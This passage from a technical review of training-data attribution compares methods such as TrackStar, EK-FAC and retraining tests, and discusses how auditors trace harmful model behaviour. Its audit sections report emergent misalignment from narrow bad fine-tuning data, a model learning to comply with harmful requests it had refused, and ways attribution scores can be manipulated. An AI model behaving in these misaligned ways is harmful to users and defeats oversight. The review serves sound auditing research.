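Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended the search to an entire pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and used TrackStar, the curvature-corrected cosine, to look for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a certain college is located. Before searching C4, they compared methods on a smaller collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, annotated to show which sentences state each fact.

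Each method chose ten sentences per fact. The relevance test checked whether any of the ten stated the fact. The influence test, called a tail-patch, trained the finished model for one more step on a single chosen sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

| How the sentences were chosen | Facts with a stating sentence in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
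|---|---|---|
| Annotated as stating the fact | all | +0.52% |
| BM25 keyword search | 77% | +0.41% |
| Gradient dot product | 11% | +0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 36% | +0.65% |
| TrackStar | 50% | +0.90% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact. But the sentences TrackStar found raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as those from keyword search, and more than the sentences that state the fact. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they searched all of C4. They conclude that finding text that states a fact is a different task from finding text that influences the model.

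The tail-patch, however, measures only a narrow kind of influence. It trains a finished model on an added sentence instead of removing one from the original training, and it does so for a single step, where gradient predictions work best. If the model already knows a fact well, training on another statement of it can hardly raise the answer's probability, even if the model first learned the fact from that same sentence. The small gain from sentences that state the fact is therefore weak evidence that they mattered little during training. TrackStar's good tail-patch result also contrasts with its low LDS in the GPT-2 test of Quirke and colleagues.

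Plain dot products did badly on both tests. Chang and colleagues found that without normalization the top results often included long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Scores also depend on how many sentences are searched. Earlier tests of fact tracing, including the one by Akyürek and colleagues, mixed the right sentences with only about 300 others. In a test of that size, TRAK had a retrieval score of 0.401, where 1 would mean that a sentence stating the fact always came first. When the search covered all 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

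For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names in it. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passages were about other people called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. With larger models and longer training, the top passages stated the fact more often.

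### Recalled facts and methods of calculation

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the training data that influences factual recall with the data that influences simple mathematics. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 questions about arithmetic, linear equations or the slope of a line between two points.

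For the smaller model, the 500 highest-scoring documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions. For the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions, they contained the answers to 30%. For the mathematics questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. A lack of answers in the documents does not fully explain this, because Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual reasoning steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

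The top documents often explained how to solve the same type of problem. For the slope questions, documents that gave the method in code or formulas were in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document's score for one slope question helped predict its score for another, whereas scores for different factual questions were mostly unrelated. Shared wording can't fully explain this correlation, because it mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

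These results suggest that an investigator should look for documents that state the answer when tracing a fact, and for examples of the method when tracing a calculation. But the results are based on scores, and Ruis and colleagues did not test them by retraining the models without the slope documents. Such documents may be so plentiful that removing the top few would make no difference. The scored documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data, so the search may have missed rare documents with large effects.

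Ruis and colleagues did retrain models in smaller fine-tuning experiments, which compare EK-FAC directly with the dot product at the final checkpoint. They scored the fine-tuning examples for 50 validation texts or questions, removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned again with five seeds. The table gives the results for the largest removals. A higher perplexity or a lower accuracy means the removed examples mattered more.

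| Examples removed | GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, perplexity | 7B model on DROP, accuracy | 7B model on RACE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.15 | 57% | 81% |
| Highest dot products | 22.45 | 43% | 79% |
| Highest EK-FAC scores | 23.05 | 38% | 74% |

On the Wikipedia text, removing the examples with the highest dot products did a third as much damage as removing those with the highest EK-FAC scores, after subtracting the damage from random removal in both cases. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, it did about three quarters as much, but with 50 questions the gap between 43% and 38% is only two or three answers. On RACE, another reading comprehension test, removing the examples with the highest dot products had an effect not clearly different from random removal.

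Gradient similarity can therefore find fine-tuning examples that matter as a group, though usually not as well as EK-FAC. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger for GPT-2 because it trained for three passes through the data instead of one, which would make curvature more important. If so, gradient similarity may fall further behind EK-FAC in pretraining, which takes many more steps.

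### Removing a property before training

Sindlinger and colleagues carried out a more direct test for pretraining. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Divide the training sentences into those with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction, and all the others.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another, from the same initial parameters, only on the sentences without the property.
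3. Select the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Score the training sentences for these items, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring ones have the property.

The second step, training a model without the relevant sentences, provides evidence about whether those sentences were necessary. The studies by Chang and Ruis lacked this step, so a passage could look relevant even though the model had learned the answer elsewhere.

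The experiment covers four grammatical phenomena. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ only slightly, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability:

- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars";
- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself";
- questions such as "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?", which linguists call a wh-island effect;
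- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore".

For the grammar tests, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from Common Corpus. For the fact tests, they used this text and a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. They considered only facts whose two entities, such as a country and its capital, appear together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first for three different wordings of the question.

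To remove the learned facts, they deleted every sentence in which their filter found both entities. If an entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also deleted the sentences that named it without the other. The table shows the results for the largest models. "Lost" items are those that only the full model got right, and "gained" items are those that only the filtered model got right.

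| Property removed | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of filtered model | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

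For three of the grammatical phenomena, filtering lowered accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, or below. Quantifiers after "there" were an exception, perhaps because the filter missed some of them. In a hand check of 100 sentences, the filter caught only 78% of the relevant ones.

The gained items suggest that some of the changes may be due to chance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one pair of models for each test and shuffled the data separately for each model, so some items would probably have changed even without filtering. Losses far outnumbered gains for quantifiers and negative polarity items, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those results. For reflexives, however, the smallest models lost 276 items after filtering and gained 312. Those losses are poor evidence that the full model had learned from the removed sentences, but the experiment still selects the lost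 items as ones that depend on reflexives.

### How often the top sentences had the property

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods: the cosine of the raw gradients at the final checkpoint, TrackStar, and K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC. All three used compressed gradients scaled to unit length. For each test item, they subtracted each training sentence's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

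| Phenomenon | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Wh-islands | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Negative polarity items | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best of the three methods on all four grammatical phenomena. Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity as consistently the weakest, although TrackStar did worse on wh-islands. TrackStar did best on facts, but at most 35% of its top sentences from Common Corpus and 26% of those from Wikipedia named both entities.

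BM25 reached 100% on reflexives, far above every gradient method. This was almost guaranteed, because the filter identified reflexives by words such as "himself". The two test sentences differ in such a word, so searching for it returns sentences that match the filter. The test measures agreement with the filter, and a method can agree perfectly without any information about what the model learned.

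For reflexives and negative polarity items, subtracting the score for the wrong answer put far more sentences with the relevant property among the top results than using the grammatical sentence alone as the query. To find out why a model wrote "himself", an investigator may therefore have to ask why it chose "himself" over "herself".

The figures for grammar and facts aren't directly comparable, because a corpus may contain many sentences with a reflexive but only a few that name both a particular person and their birthplace. If 1,000 of 5 million sentences support a fact, a random choice of ten will include one of them about once in 500 attempts. A share of 26% is therefore far better than chance, even though most of the top sentences don't contain the fact.

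With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for facts named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these fragments to scaling gradients to unit length, because a single name can make up much of a short text's gradient. Cosine similarity can therefore favour very short passages.

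The filter also deleted sentences that name only one entity if that entity was less common, and the model could have lost a fact because of some of those deletions. But a sentence counts as correct in the precision figures only if it names both entities, so the figures underestimate how many of the top sentences came from the deleted text.

### Why so few facts disappeared

Filtering changed the model's knowledge more than the drop of 3.2 percentage points on Wikipedia suggests. The full model had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts. The filtered model lost 261 of these, or 40%, and gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. On Common Corpus, the filtered model lost 52 of 113 learned facts and gained 30.

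The remaining 398 Wikipedia facts survived the deletion of every sentence in which the filter found both entities. There are several possible reasons:

- The filter may have missed text that states the fact, for example when one sentence names a person and the next gives the birthplace.
- The model may guess from general patterns, such as a link between surnames and nationalities.
- It may rule out other answers using related facts.

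If a model trained on the filtered corpus still produces a fact, the deleted sentences were not necessary for it, even if the full model learned from them. A top-ten list that contains none of those sentences could then be right or wrong about what the answer depends on. The filtering experiment can't show which, because it leaves the listed sentences in the corpus.

Sindlinger and colleagues explain some of the gains by competition between answers. Removing sentences about Warsaw can make the model less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so that Prague comes first. Other gains may be due to chance. If all 158 gains were due to chance, and chance caused as many losses as gains, then 158 of the 261 losses would also be due to chance and only 103 to filtering.

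This calculation is rough, but it affects how to interpret the low precision for facts. The scores were tested only on lost facts, on the assumption that the model had learned them from the deleted sentences. If many were lost by chance, even a perfect method would often rank other sentences first. Training a second full model on the same data in a different order would show how many facts are gained or lost without any filtering.

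### Deleting the indirect evidence

Models can learn a grammatical construction from sentences that don't contain it. In 2024, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data and found that models still learned the construction with the help of related ones. Researchers call sentences that help in this way indirect evidence, but it is hard to guess in advance which sentences will help.

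Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence scores to find sentences that served as indirect evidence for grammatical phenomena, then deleted them. They trained five small language models from different initial parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used a set of sentence pairs as the query and scored every training sentence with a normalized version of EK-FAC. They set aside the sentences that a filter identified as direct examples and treated the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.

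They then retrained each model without this group, using the same initial parameters and data order. For comparison, they instead removed random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies, or the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the query according to BM25. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs they had not used for scoring. Including further tests of smaller removals and direct examples, they retrained 270 models.

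The table shows average accuracy for five of the 15 phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random sentences removed | BM25 choices removed | Indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| "This" and "those" with the right form of the noun | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
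| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Reflexives in sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

For every phenomenon and all five models, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but removing another phenomenon's lowered it by only 0.3, so the high-scoring sentences weren't just generally useful training text.

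This is strong evidence that EK-FAC can find groups of sentences that influence a small model's grammatical choices, even when the sentences are not obvious examples of the rule. It doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are accurate, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. They compared the effects of removing different groups, but did not compare predicted changes with measured ones.

For two phenomena, deleting only the 20,000 highest-scoring sentences caused about three fifths of the extra drop from deleting all 60,000. The top third therefore appears to have mattered more than the rest, but this is only weak evidence that the scores rank individual sentences correctly. The experiment also did not test plain gradient similarity, which takes less compute, so its success is not evidence for that method.

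Accuracy on some phenomena fell far below 50%, which makes it less clear that the deleted sentences had taught the model a rule. In the last row of the table, the retrained models chose the ungrammatical sentence about 94% of the time, whereas a model that knew nothing about reflexives might be expected to guess. Deleting the sentences that most favoured one choice may have left behind those that favoured the other. Dai and colleagues say that, for phenomena the models had not learned well, the removals may have changed preferences about the test's sentence templates instead of grammatical knowledge.

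The boundary between direct and indirect evidence is also uncertain. One sentence in the indirect group contains the phrase "those products", which follows the rule for "this" and "those" exactly. The filter let it through because "products" was not on its list of nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so they don't know how common such cases are.

For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, deleting 60,000 of those examples did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence. This does not show that indirect evidence matters more, because the deleted direct examples were selected at random, while the deleted indirect ones had the highest scores. Up to 87% of a phenomenon's direct examples also remained in the corpus.

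### Error or indirect evidence

When a top-scoring passage has no obvious connection to the output, either the score is wrong or the passage influenced the model in an unexpected way. Both happen, and reading the passage is often not enough to tell which.

Some cases look like errors. When Chang and colleagues' model correctly named Detroit as the city where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar's top passage was an announcement for a podcast about comics and films. Searching a huge corpus makes such errors likely. An ordinary random projection to 65,536 numbers, the size Chang and colleagues used, typically changes a cosine by about 0.004. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the largest change would be about 0.023, enough to rank an unrelated passage above one with a true cosine of 0.02.

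Other cases have a plausible explanation. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, most of the top sentences without the grammatical property had some related feature. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". TrackStar's top passage for the origin of Disneyland's name stated that Gerlaw City was named after Robert Gerlaw. The model may have learned from such passages that places are often named after people, but a reader can find a similar explanation for many passages that had no effect.

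Retraining without the unexpected passages can help distinguish real influence from scoring errors. The experiment has to remove these passages as a group, leave the direct evidence in place, and compare the result with removing similar passages that have low scores. If removing the high-scoring group does no more damage, its scores were probably errors, or other text made the group redundant. If removing it does more damage on new queries of the same kind, at least some of the passages had a real influence.

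Dai and colleagues ran this experiment for grammar, and the result suggests that the sentences as a group did influence the model. Some individual sentences may still have been scored wrongly, because removing a group in which half the scores were meaningless could still do more damage than removing a random group.

For facts, an equivalent test would delete high-scoring sentences that name only one of the fact's two entities. It would compare the result with deleting low-scoring sentences that name the same entity, because losing any text about Buenos Aires might make a model worse at answering questions about it. Sindlinger and colleagues did not separate sentences that name one entity from those that name both, and the tail-patch test of Chang and colleagues trains a finished model further on passages instead of removing them.

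Direct and indirect evidence may also substitute for each other. A model might answer correctly with either one and fail only without both, so removing one at a time would make each look unimportant. Testing this would require training four models: one on the full corpus, one without the direct evidence, one without the indirect evidence, and one without either. Sindlinger and colleagues removed direct evidence but did not remove the high-scoring indirect sentences as a separate group, and Dai and colleagues did not remove both kinds of evidence together.

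## What influence scores can support in an audit

Auditors use influence scores to make claims about particular texts, and a score that is good enough for one claim may be useless for another. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and an auditor has the texts its developer used for fine-tuning. The auditor might report that one text deserves a closer look, that a set of texts caused the advice, that a set made no difference, or that one supplier's data accounts for a third of the problem.

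### What each claim requires

Calling a document a lead means only that it is worth reading or testing. Because a missed lead can end the investigation while a false one only wastes some time, the method needs a record of finding known sources among a realistic number of other texts, and it should find more of them than a keyword search does. It doesn't have to predict the effect of removing a document from the training data.

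Claiming that a set of texts caused the behaviour is riskier, because a developer may then delete the set or a court may hold its owner responsible. The main danger is blaming texts that did not cause the behaviour. To support the claim, the auditor needs to compare a model trained without the set to models trained without similar texts that the scores did not flag. The auditor must also state whether the claim is about one particular training run or the average over runs.

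Low influence scores are poor evidence that a set of training texts did not matter, because each of twenty copies of a fact can score close to zero even when the group is essential. Retraining without the set is better evidence, but only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Even then, finding no effect shows only that the model could do without the texts, and it may still have learned from them.

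An owner's share depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and the LDS doesn't test sizes. It also depends on the rule for dividing credit. If two publishers supply the same useful fact, leave-one-out gives each of them nothing, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. No experiment can decide which rule is fair. Computing exact Shapley values for ten owners requires training 1,024 models, one for every combination of owners, and more if runs are repeated with new seeds.

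### Planted harmful examples

Some tests imitate an audit by planting the cause of a behavior in the training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20 to 230 harmless ones. They used harmful requests and answers as queries and ranked the fine-tuning examples with several methods, including DataInf, a fast approximation of the influence function, and representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and uses no gradients. The table shows how often each method ranked a harmful example first for Llama 2.

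| Harmful share of the data | Gradient dot product | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, a random guess would have been right 8% of the time, and the dot product did far worse. Something other than noise must have pushed harmless examples to the top. For an answer about insider trading, it ranked an explanation of linear regression first. For Mistral, the other model, the dot product ranked a harmful example first 21% of the time. Representation similarity nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but it did not find them all. For Mistral, its top 20 contained only 16% of the 20 harmful examples.

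Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly on large language models in most settings. They blame damping, which they argue makes the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix, and gradients that become unreliable as training converges. Their most basic objection is that a change in parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, but the model carried out fewer than 1% of harmful requests after training on the harmless data and 91% after training on the harmful data.

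This objection is weak, because the influence function multiplies the parameter shift by the query gradient rather than measuring only how far the parameters move. Two shifts of the same length can therefore have opposite effects on the query. The argument about damping also has a gap, because the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity only in directions with little curvature. DataInf estimates curvature from the training gradients, so the curvature it estimates lies in the directions of those gradients.

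The test also assumes that the harmful examples caused the harmful answers. This is reasonable for the group as a whole, since fine-tuning on harmless examples alone barely changed the model's behaviour. The assumption is less safe in the other tests, which count an example as correct if it belongs to the same category as the query, such as the same type of arithmetic problem. The results are strong evidence that raw dot products can point an auditor to the wrong examples, but they don't measure how well any method predicts the effect of removing examples.

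### Toxic data and false facts

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the search harder by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a second version, they also added between 66 and 121 safe refusals of harmful requests. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others and about 0.01 or less if the order is random. The table gives averages over three sets of unsafe examples, for Llama models with one and eight billion parameters.

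| Method | 1B, no refusals | 1B, refusals added | 8B, no refusals | 8B, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 | not tested | not tested |
| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

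WildGuard is a language model trained to recognize unsafe content. It reads only the texts, so its scores don't depend on the audited model. The refusals hardly affected its results, but they distorted those of all the other methods in the table. Jiao and colleagues attribute this distortion to the refusals being similar in style to the unsafe examples.

The choice of query mattered even more. An auditor usually starts from an output of the audited model, but these results come from queries with answers taken from the datasets. When Jiao and colleagues used a Pythia model's own unsafe answers instead, the gradient cosine's score fell from 0.65 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.00 to 0.003 on another, which is no better than a random order.

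For each of four methods, they also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Removing LESS's choices gave the lowest rate of severely unsafe answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, although WildGuard was better on average at recognizing unsafe text. The most influential examples may therefore not be the ones that look most unsafe. But the size of the effect is uncertain. On one dataset, removing LESS's choices lowered the 8B model's rate from 41% to 23%, whereas a model trained with no unsafe examples had a rate of 32%. Removing 30 examples is unlikely to help more than removing all 97 unsafe ones, so part of the drop is probably due to chance.

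For their factual test, Jiao and colleagues trained models on data in which half of the examples with a particular answer contained a consistent error, such as Google in place of Microsoft. They took outputs that repeated the error and looked for the corrupted examples. Then they removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained. These are the results for the 8B model:

| Method | Corrupted examples found in the top 50 | Outputs with the error after retraining |
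|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 31% | 27% |
| Gradient dot product | 23% | 33% |
| LESS | 49% | 23% |
| Representation similarity | 63% | 20% |
| Gradient cosine | 63% | 1% |

Gradient cosine and representation similarity found the same share of corrupted examples, but removing the examples selected by gradient cosine almost eliminated the error. This is an unusually good result for gradient similarity, though for the two smaller models its lead over the best other method was small or absent. The experiment also didn't test removing random examples for comparison. The queries were outputs that had contained the error in five out of five attempts, so some would probably have changed after any retraining.

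Simple methods can look much better when the sources share wording with the queries. On an older fact-tracing dataset with this overlap, BM25 found 87% of the sources for the 8B model, while the gradient cosine found 26%.

### Causes confirmed by retraining

Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to trace knowledge of dangerous biology, and compared removing the highest-scoring tokens with removing random ones. They started with a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had strongly filtered its training data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of texts containing hazardous knowledge. MAGIC scored each token's contribution to the model's performance on a multiple-choice biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

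The effect was about 21 times that of random removal, but it lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 6%. Quirke and colleagues report a single comparison without a margin of error. MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run, so its success is not evidence that gradient similarity would have found the same tokens.

Many behaviours have no single correct text whose loss could serve as the query. One example is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. According to Quirke and colleagues, Jaburi and colleagues traced it in 2025 by generating several answers to each prompt and having a language model grade them for misalignment. They combined the gradients of all the answers into the query gradient, weighting each by its grade relative to the average for that prompt. Filtering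 the fine-tuning data by the resulting scores reduced misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, and in some cases more.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) represents a behaviour as a direction v in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. The method replaces the gradient of the query loss in the influence function with the gradient of v · a(x), where a(x) is the vector of activations at one layer for a text x. This is meant to avoid matches that depend on incidental wording. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned legal matters, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the new method picked out data about crime and conspiracy theories.

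Researchers fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait under study. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the trait stronger than training on the full dataset did. Concept queries worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

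Much faster methods were often competitive with the influence function. Measuring how strongly each training text activates the direction v took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, versus 1,161 for the influence function. This fast method gave the best results on real assistant conversations. Training on only the 5% of the data it rated safest matched the instruction-following score from training on the full dataset and lowered the harmfulness score from 2.3 to 0.8. However, the method sometimes failed completely on a dataset of faulty mathematical solutions, whose content had little to do with the trait.

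*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also reports that filtering the training data by influence and then retraining raised or lowered emergent misalignment, as the scores predicted. The most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for the ranking. Filtering by a rubric for features such as wrongness and assertiveness worked less well than filtering by influence.

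A probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, can identify training data that contributes to a behaviour without using gradient scores. OLMo 2 7B learned during preference training to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that filtering out the examples flagged by a probe and retraining significantly reduced this behaviour.

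All these confirmations come from fine-tuning or preference training. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, retrained a small model from scratch on two million tokens of literary text. Their method makes two versions of the finished model, one trained slightly towards an output and one slightly away from it, then ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the two. Removing the 20 to 100 text segments it ranked highest raised the output's loss more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or text embeddings. They tested only four outputs, so this is weak evidence about which method is best.

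### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

An auditor rarely knows whether a behaviour has a small set of causes. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples sampled from its developer's data. They studied seven behaviours, including the use of bold type, refusals, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples as ranked by EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations, or a language model that read and rated every text.

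For most behaviours, removing the flagged examples worked no better than removing random ones, with refusal the main exception. The habit of calling feelings or concerns valid persisted after 10% of the data was removed, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned feelings or concerns along with the word "valid".

Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a problem with a known cause. The data contained 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless examples. Rosser and Lee used each method to choose which half of the data to remove.

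| Examples removed | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC's choices | 71% | 12.2% |
| The probe's choices | 76% | 2.7% |
| The language model's choices | 97% | 0.0% |

The probe and the language model can clearly find a cause when there is one. EK-FAC did little better than random removal. With 800 answers per model, the difference between 13.9% and 12.2% is about one standard error, before allowing for variation between training runs.

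Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired them before this stage and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples caused them, though every scoring method will rank some examples highest. Refusal did not increase after training on coding problems alone, but adding the flagged examples to the coding data restored the increase.

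### Useful filters with inaccurate scores

A filter can work well even if most of its individual scores are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 texts are about medicine. 100 of the medical texts raise the rate of dangerous advice, each by the same amount, and the other 9,900 texts have no effect. A method ranks all the medical texts above the rest, but in random order among themselves.

The 500 texts with the highest gradient similarity scores will include about 50 that matter, while a random 500 will include about 5. If the effects add up, removing the top 500 will have ten times the effect of removing a random 500. But nine out of ten texts in the top 500 had no effect, and the method can't distinguish them from the ones that did.

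If influence scores flag medical texts only for their subject, removing 500 randomly chosen medical texts would have the same effect as removing the flagged ones. An auditor therefore needs a comparison set that matches the flagged set in subject, length and source. The biosecurity experiment didn't match its random tokens in this way, so that result alone doesn't show how much MAGIC's scores added beyond identifying which tokens concerned biology. Even a well-matched comparison supports a claim only about the whole set, and isn't enough to justify blaming one text or paying one author.

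### Where a statement came from

Sometimes an auditor only wants to know the provenance of a model's answer, meaning which document contains the information in it. If there are several copies of an article, any one of them can be a correct source, even if deleting that copy would not change the model's answer.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a provenance test from 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They trained nine models further on the articles and asked short questions about them. Since the subjects don't exist, the models could not have learned the facts elsewhere. The collection also included rewritten versions that kept the facts, as well as "anti-documents" that kept the subject and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer. A method that only matches the subject will rank the anti-documents highly.

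For plain questions, the best of eleven text-search methods put a correct source in its top ten 56% of the time. A ranking model trained on other articles with known sources did so 77% of the time. For indirect questions, the figures were 12% and 18%. The comparison included no gradient-based scores. The researchers warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it.

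A developer can also prepare for such questions during training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a way to train a model to associate what it learns with tags that identify the source data. An auditor can't add these tags after training, and even a correct tag doesn't show what the model would have done without that source.

### Audits with only a final checkpoint

Outside auditors often have a model's final parameters and no other record of its training. MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues point out that, for models such as Llama and Qwen, auditors can therefore use these methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves. Gradient similarity and influence functions need only one checkpoint, but they also need the candidate texts. A high score is not evidence that a text was in the training data.

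The auditor can do more if the behaviour arose during fine-tuning and the developer has published the earlier checkpoint and the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee could rerun that stage for OLMo, although they used less data and a form of training that takes less compute. Their model gave usable assistant-style answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the developer's model. A cause found in such a copy may not be the cause of the behaviour in the original model.

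### Scores that people have a reason to change

Once payments or penalties depend on influence scores, the people involved may try to manipulate them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains a model can change which examples rank highest while keeping its accuracy almost the same. The demonstration used logistic regression on image features, not language models, and the paper also proved that some examples' scores can't be manipulated this way. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that data suppliers could also manipulate their data to inflate attribution-based payments by at least 185% in image classification and text generation.

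Scores can also shift without any intent to deceive. In *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), further training with ordinary techniques lowered book authors' share of payments under TRAK from 72% to 65%, and to 26% in the most extreme case. This is consistent with how gradients shrink as a model learns a text better, which can lower the text's score regardless of what the text contributed. Keating and colleagues argue that the model kept the value of the book authors' work because it imitated their styles at least as well as before. But in the most extreme case, its accuracy at predicting unseen text by these authors fell from 68% to 48%. Keating and colleagues also did not retrain the model without the books, so the experiment doesn't establish how far the payments departed from the books' real effects.

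An auditor should choose the queries and methods independently of anyone with a stake in the result, and should compute scores at several checkpoints if the developer has kept them. If the scores change a lot between checkpoints, that would be a reason not to base payments on any one checkpoint.

### A procedure with retraining

The following procedure tests whether a set of fine-tuning texts caused a behaviour:

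1. Fix the target before computing any scores. Write down how to measure the behaviour, whether the claim concerns one run or the average over runs, and the smallest effect that would matter. Set aside test questions that play no part in the scoring.
2. Train again on all the data and check that the behaviour appears.
3. Score the texts with at least one gradient method and several simple baselines, such as keyword search, representation similarity and a classifier that reads the texts. Test the same methods on a planted cause.
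4. Choose the flagged set, including duplicates and close paraphrases of the top-ranked texts.
5. Draw random sets of the same size, matched for subject, length and source.
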